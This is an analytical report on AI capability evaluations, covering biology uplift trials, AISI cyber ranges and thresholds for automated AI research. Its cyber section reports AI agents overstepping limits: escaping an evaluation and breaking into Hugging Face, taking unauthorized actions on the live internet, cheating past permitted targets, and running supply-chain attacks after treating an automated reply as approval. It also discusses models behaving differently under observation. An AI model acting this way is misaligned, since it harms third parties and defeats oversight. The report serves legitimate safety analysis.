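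The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial shows that a model greatly helps novices, the finding probably applies to later models too, since they are usually at least as capable. A finding of no uplift may not hold for the next model. A developer that relies on trials to rule out a danger would therefore need to keep repeating them, though one trial might be enough to establish the danger.

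Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models and users improve. Repeated trials won't remove the delay, but they could show whether uplift is growing and how quickly. That would help developers judge how far current models have advanced beyond the last ones tested.

### Do tests overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

One interpretation of this evidence is that biology tests overstate the danger. Experts write most test questions in technical language, and someone who can ask such a question already knows a lot. Novices may not know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to act on a right one. The novices in the laboratory trial also did not face some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because they had a working laboratory and materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

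Developers distinguish between knowledge and risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge but rates the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating takes account of Anthropic's safeguards as well as the model's abilities, so it isn't evidence that the model would be harmless without those safeguards.

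Trials with novices may instead understate the danger, especially from skilled people. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, couldn't study between sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help. An attacker might spend a year on the project and work with others. Someone with training could also spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, and would already know how to do the manual work. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about expertise and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

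Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but not how often others fail. Working with living material may also require different skills from making an explosive.

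There is also some sign that trained people are trying to use AI to build biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports on a catalogue of misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the catalogue before publication, interpreted it as showing state-sponsored weapons developers using advanced AI. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists involved had a legitimate purpose. Even if they did not, we can't tell from their use of Claude how much it helped them.

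Which interpretation is right matters more for some thresholds than for others. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concern people with little or basic training, so a trial with novices is directly relevant. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns teams with expert backing, and a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about them. There is also less evidence about whether models have reached that threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not, largely because the model fell short during red-teaming in areas such as strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

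A trial could distinguish between the two interpretations by giving novices and trained biologists the same harmless laboratory project, with half of each group using a current model and the other half only the internet. If tests overstate the danger, neither group should gain much from the model, even in a trial large enough to detect a doubling. If trials with novices understate the danger from skilled people, the biologists should gain far more than the novices. If the novices also gained a lot, the 2025 results would no longer hold for current models.

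The project would have to be hard enough to show whether a model helps the biologists. If 80% of them succeeded without a model, even a perfect model could raise their success rate by only 20 percentage points, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it was of little use to experts. They could avoid this by choosing a project that most of the biologists would fail to finish on their own, and by measuring how long each stage took as well as how many people completed it.

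## Do results from simulated cyberattacks carry over to real networks?

Tests of hacking can be more realistic than tests of weapon-building, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it from start to finish. A model that takes over the network has shown it can carry out a whole attack, at least on that network. The remaining question is how closely the practice network resembles the ones real attackers face.

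### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

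Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy imitates a well-secured company that does sensitive research.

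The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with the Zero Energy figures that Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
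| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The numbers of attempts are small, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was stronger. AISI points out that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, so a developer that tests only an early version may rely on an outdated result.

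A range also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attack. With a 90% chance per step, it finishes only 3% of its attempts. It needs about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of them, and 98.4% to finish 60%. This helps explain how a model can do well on single puzzles but rarely finish a range, and why small gains in reliability can then raise its completion rate quickly. The calculation is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model that fails at one can often try another way.

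Counting completed steps measures partial progress that counting finished attacks misses. The early version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But when a model gets stuck, its step count doesn't reveal how it would have handled the later steps. The early version failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial ones.

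### What the simulations leave out

The simulated networks The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. There are no security staff or defensive tools to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. That uncertainty matters because OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity specifies hardened targets.

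Active defenders could greatly reduce an AI model's success rate. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finishes a 32-step range in 60% of its attempts when nobody is watching. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing Larch and shutting it out at each step, its success rate would fall to about 12%. However, an attacker willing to target any company could try twenty similar ones and, if the attempts were independent, would have a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one. Active defenders may therefore protect a particular company fairly well without doing much to stop attackers who can choose among many.

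AISI built Zero Energy to be more realistic. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range has automated protection software and no planted route for the model to find. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

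Zero Energy still had no security team. AISI also turned off one standard protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the network had no real users or cloud identity services. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach on their own. Mathur reports that the next version will correct this and test models from both outside and inside the network.

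Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It therefore describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for the models' ability to attack this network, but the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against companies whose staff would fight back.

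According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulation results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks without human help.

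Testers can avoid some artificiality by using real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on tests against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean it can defeat every hardened target.

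OpenAI also used real software to check whether Astra was just remembering published flaws. After Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, OpenAI built another from 20 flaws published more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have remembered those two, but the test covers only one part of an attack.

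### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations. It claimed that the model was a major advance in finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models to make important software safer. This gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

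Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the model was close to the existing trend. AISLE, a startup that has a commercial interest because it sells security products, claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. For writing exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. This counts against Marcus's argument, though a 3-month lead for Mythos would be modest, and one of the tests with the largest jumps was Anthropic's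 own.

People disagreed partly because they were discussing different versions of the model. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, 262% more serious flaws were recorded in May than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. To tell whether the increase came from a better model or from more searching, researchers would have to give an older model an equal budget on the same software.

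AISLE's claim doesn't settle this either, because recognizing a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw. A small model may recognize the flaw whenever it sees that section, but if it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound sections, it will produce about 500 false alarms. A model that can write a working exploit can check which alarms are real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

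The model's results on curl, a heavily checked code library, were much less impressive. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. But if those tools had already found nearly everything, even an excellent new one would have had little left to find.

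Mythos Preview could have been dangerous whether or not it was ahead of the trend. When abilities are improving quickly, a model that is exactly on trend can still be the first to cross a threshold. A large leap matters mainly because it gives developers and defenders less time to prepare.

### Similar scores, different release decisions

GPT-5.5 was available to the public by the end of April. Willison (2026) contrasted this with Mythos Preview, which AISI had found comparable. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure AISI later gave as 3 of 10.

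To control the risk, Anthropic limited who could use its model, while OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Restricting access still offers protection if safeguards fail, but it also keeps the model from defenders who haven't been approved. Relying on safeguards lets many more people benefit, though the safeguards can obstruct defenders too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that guardrails on American models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyze a break-in it suffered in July 2026, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

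The two decisions were less inconsistent than they look from the scores, because AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic restricted. But neither decision followed from the scores alone, since each company also had to judge how well its safeguards would work and how much defenders would gain from early access.

The lack of a catastrophe in the few weeks after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about the model's capability, though some skeptics cited it to argue that restricting Mythos Preview was unnecessary. The model may not have been very dangerous, but it is also possible that OpenAI's safeguards worked or that attackers had not yet learned to use it.

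### When the targets were real

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during its own tests, after a mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files.

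Poor isolation partly explains these incidents. Testers had removed the models' safeguards and then failed to contain them, so a skeptic could argue that the incidents show careless testing rather than especially capable models. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, and a criminal with an ordinary account doesn't have a model with its safeguards removed.

But poor isolation only explains how the models reached the organizations. Breaking in took hacking ability, and a model without it would have done little harm even with full internet access. One objection to the ranges also doesn't apply to the break-ins, because nobody had designed these systems for a model to defeat. OpenAI says that its strongest model, Astra, for which it could not rule out Critical capability, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

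A few successful break-ins can't show how often AI models succeed against real networks. Victims and developers disclose the attacks that worked, while many failures go unreported or unnoticed. The disclosures also contain little information about how strong the victims' defenses were.

Over four days in July, agents on two of AISI's cyber challenges took unauthorized action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organizations. All were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to win over the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attack.

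The agents' instructions may have contributed to this. OpenAI says AISI told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. AISI had also found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations, and that this cheating included going beyond the permitted targets. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

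### Testing the same behavior in simulation

In September, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. The test was entirely simulated, and the filters that block such behavior were switched off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI reworded the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally carried out an attack. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes proceeded as if the reply were approval.

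These rates combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds:

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds once it tries)

Astra succeeded in 29.2% of runs, but it may not have tried in all of them. If it tried in only 30% of runs, it succeeded almost every time it tried. The 29.2% figure is therefore a minimum for how often Astra succeeds at this attack in these conditions when it tries. But the gap between Astra and Sol could reflect a difference in skill, in willingness to break the rules, or both.

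Help Net Security reports that AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have noticed that the environment was artificial and behaved differently. It might have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody would be hurt, or more careful because it thought somebody was watching. The developers it deceived were also simulated, and real ones might be harder to fool. AISI still thought Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

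### What attackers have done with weaker models

By the autumn, criminals and state-backed groups were using AI to attack real networks. Much of the evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out many stages of an attack. The FBI found that most of its users relied on cheap Chinese models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike said that one Chinese group had used the program to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

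These attacks are good evidence that success in a weakly defended range can carry over to real networks, since attackers used cheap models with few guardrails to break into such networks. The attacks don't show what a model can do entirely by itself, because people chose the targets and set the goals.

The attacks also help show when a range's lack of defenders matters. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that current tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed. An alarm is of limited use if the attacker steals the data within minutes and the staff need an hour to decide whether to shut a system down. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to react. The lack of defenders is therefore a more serious limitation for results on hardened networks than for results on weak ones.

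It is less clear how much the tools helped attackers. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the tools had changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques used or the flaws targeted. The FBI said that the program allowed people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations. Both can be right, because a tool that only saves an expert time may let a beginner do something they could not do before. A threshold that requires novel attacks would miss much of this harm.

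### How much did the real events settle, and at what cost?

The break-ins in the summer and autumn of 2026 make it hard to argue that models succeed only because testers make their ranges easy. It is still disputed whether models would also succeed against networks with strong security and a team that responds to attacks. No model in AISI's ranges has faced such a team, and the break-ins don't show whether any victim had one that responded in time.

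The tests that produced this evidence also affected organizations that had never agreed to take part. These incidents have made realistic testing harder. OpenAI says AISI had given the agents internet access partly to bring their conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI has since tightened that access and begun adding real-time monitoring, according to SecurityBrief UK, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A model that can't download tools or look up information may do worse than an attacker would with the same model, so safer tests may understate what it can do.

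Testers could safely study the effect of active defenders by adding a security team to an isolated range. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. If it ran the same model with and without the defenders, the difference in completed attacks would show how much their absence had inflated the earlier scores.

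## How can anyone tell whether AI is able to automate AI research?

Testers can build a practice network for a model to attack, but they can't recreate an AI company for it to run, because AI research takes months, a great deal of computing, and code and models that companies keep secret. Outside trials can reproduce small pieces of the work, but its effect on how fast a company's models improve can be seen only inside the company, which usually does the measuring.

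People who fear losing control of AI watch for the ability to automate AI research because it could speed up the development of every other ability. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to test it and prepare safeguards. Anthropic warns that its current ways of assessing and reducing risk might then become infeasible. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, the company described three possible futures. The trend may stall, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. People may keep setting the direction while AI multiplies their work, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI systems may improve themselves without people directing the process.

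Automation could also undermine safety evidence, because an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might tamper with tests or with the training of its successors. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested the model and analyze the results. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

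### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with more efficient use of it. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

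Anthropic had designed a set of tasks to rule out AI R&D-4. The table shows how Opus 4.6 did, mostly on its best attempt.

| Task | Score needed | Opus 4.6 | Human work the needed score represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level machine-learning code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | Between 1 and 8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 4 to 8 hours |
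| Write a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 | 4 hours |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | Error of 5.86 | Not given |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% | 40 hours |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Not given |

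Low scores on the tasks would have shown that a model hadn't reached the threshold, but high scores don't show that it can do an entry-level researcher's job. The tasks have clear goals and take a person a working week at most, while a researcher has to manage a vague project for weeks and decide what matters. Once Opus had passed most of the tasks, the results could no longer show whether it had reached the threshold, and Anthropic said it would probably stop using the tasks.

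One other result suggested the opposite. Anthropic used 45 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified to test for a lower level of ability, and Opus solved 21.24 of them on average, below the threshold of 22.5. The faulty problems that OpenAI found in that benchmark may explain part of the shortfall.

### A survey of 16 employees

With the tests exhausted, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

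Several of those last five had given inconsistent answers. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job.

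METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, whatever the count. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimous even though the group considered meeting the threshold almost as likely as not.

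The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding on the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up with only the five people whose answers implied more capability. This could only lower their number, and the other eleven might also have misunderstood. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But because of its own randomized trials with software developers, METR doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

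Anthropic preferred a survey because it thinks measuring AI's real effects on its research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks, and it considers a survey a first step towards that. It avoided surveying only the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. The comments were more informative than the count. Several people said the model had enough "raw power" and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some help, but that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic's internal usage data also showed the model failing at many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

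The critics mostly objected to the method, not the release. Transformer's *Going in blind* called such methods "flimsy" and quoted METR's Chris Painter, who feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a survey, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model was correct.

METR eventually agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came after the model's release, and a threshold is supposed to inform a decision made before release.

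Anthropic reduced the harm a wrong verdict could do by acting partly as if Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. It admitted to being in a "gray zone". On February 10, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, so that it didn't have to rely only on a subjective judgment. The public version has redactions, but Anthropic gave the full text to its technical employees and planned to show it to some external reviewers.

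### One threshold in place of two

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with a single one, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way. The change removed the lower threshold and the commitment to write a safety case when a model reached it.

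This means the same model can get a different verdict. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher but made progress only 50% faster would have reached AI R&D-4, yet it falls short of the new threshold. Anthropic also no longer had to decide whether Opus 4.6 or its successors had reached the old threshold, which it had found hard to rule out. Critics can reasonably find the timing convenient, and Anthropic itself had argued that when a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, developers are discouraged from declaring that they have reached it.

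There is still a good case for measuring pace, because it would catch AI that greatly accelerates progress without fully automating research, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. METR objected to Anthropic's earlier reasoning on these grounds. The new policy also added a separate threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage, which covers part of AI R&D-4's purpose.

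But a rise in pace may become visible only after a company relies on the model, whereas the company could in principle try the model in an entry-level job first. Anthropic has also kept refining what it means by a doubling.

| Version of the policy | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is double what it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause |
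| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI |

Since April, Anthropic has also been able to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. The July wording is stricter in another small way. In April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but Anthropic now requires that this "seems likely".

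To see how much the wording matters, suppose that the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model, tracks an index of AI capability. The index rose 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024. The fastest it has risen over a long period without much help from AI is 15 points a year, and it is now rising by 26. Under the February wording, the threshold is 20 points a year, so Larch has reached it. Under the April wording, the threshold depends on how fast the index would be rising without AI. An analyst who thinks it would be rising by 12 points a year will set the threshold at 24 and say Larch has reached it. Another, who thinks that extra computing alone would have produced a rise of 16, will set the threshold at 32 and say Larch hasn't reached it. Under the July wording, the index must also rise by at least 30 points a year, so Larch hasn't reached the threshold whichever analyst is right.

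The rate without AI is something nobody can observe, because no leading company is doing the same research without AI.

### Why busy models don't necessarily double the pace

Anthropic distinguishes between doubling its researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. If models normally gain 3-fold from extra computing and 3-fold from better methods each year, they improve 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Researchers who work twice as fast may not achieve that, because they still share the same chips for their experiments. The median person in the Opus 4.6 survey already reported being 100% more productive, and estimates ranged from 30% to 700%.

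The share of work that AI does can be misleading for a similar reason. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people reviewing that code had become the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

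1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If writing code takes up 40% of the time spent on a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

The same formula helps reconcile two of Anthropic's figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, although it was significantly faster. If the 26% is a share of working time, and that work became instantaneous while everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI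 also helps with the other 74%, so the true speedup could be higher. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which gives outsiders another reason to want the underlying records.

OpenAI chose a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built one, though people still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim can still be true, since interns need help, but this much intervention shows that the milestone is far from full automation.

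Outsiders have tested smaller pieces of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions their own way. But the failures fit Anthropic staff's complaints about taste and judgment, which the older tests hardly measured.

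METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research concerned a much higher level of capability. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

### Reached or not reached?

These findings are compatible with one another, but they support different answers depending on the definition.

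| Definition of automated AI research | Has AI reached it? |
|---|---|
| Writes most of a company's code | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Does research tasks lasting a few days under human direction | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Fully replaces an entry-level researcher | Anthropic said no for Opus 4.6, with difficulty, and has since dropped the threshold |
| Doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic said no in August, but METR's Ajeya Cotra later thought its models appeared to have done so |
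| Fully automates AI research | No for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR |

The disagreement over whether AI has doubled the pace of research is the hardest to settle. METR estimated that the pace in October 2026 was double that of a year earlier, but Anthropic's policy compares the pace with what it would be without AI. If AI was already making research 20% faster a year earlier, and caused all of the later increase, the pace is now 2.4 times what it would be without AI. But if half of the added speed came from more computing and staff, AI's contribution is smaller and may still be well below the threshold. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough that, even if everyone agreed on the causes, they could still disagree about whether the threshold had been reached.

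### What outsiders would need to see

To check a claim about the pace of progress, outsiders would need test scores and completion dates for a company's unreleased models. They would also need to know how much computing and how many people went into each model, or they couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of a larger budget. METR recommends tracking research spending and the efficiency of training methods, which might reveal an acceleration earlier than a staff survey would. Before it sees the results, the company should also publish its estimate of how fast progress would be without AI.

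Surveys would be more useful if people could give any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%". METR also asks for more respondents, neutral wording and details of how long each person had used the model. For measures like Anthropic's 26%, an outside reviewer could take a random sample of projects and check who chose the question, how often people stepped in and whether the result was good.

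A company could get better evidence by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a month and comparing how much they finish with how much the other teams finish. This would measure productivity rather than rely on opinions about it. It still wouldn't measure the pace of progress, because the teams share computing and discoveries, and a month is too short to show whether the extra work leads to a better model.

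Outsiders also need the right to investigate and to publish what they find. METR's review of the survey went ahead without redactions, but Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic promises a full external review when it has heavily redacted a Risk Report and concluded that a model in the report crosses the AI research threshold. An outside check is therefore guaranteed only after the company decides that a model has crossed the threshold, although wrongly deciding that it hasn't is the more dangerous error. In late April 2026, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request a review at other times.

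## Who decides when the tests do not settle the question?

The developer decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reports. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's policy. Both companies have released models without knowing whether the models had reached a threshold, and applied that threshold's safeguards as a precaution. Both first did this in 2025 because of the risk from biological weapons, and OpenAI has since done it for cybersecurity.

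### From "not yet determined" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic was the first company to apply stricter protections before tests had settled whether a model needed them, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them partly to practice using them before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model.

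This left people unsure what Anthropic was claiming. One reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online post, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. There was no difference for users, since the same filters blocked the same questions. But Anthropic had not claimed that the model was dangerous, so it could later drop the protections without retracting anything.

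OpenAI did the same in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT agent system card* said the company would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review.

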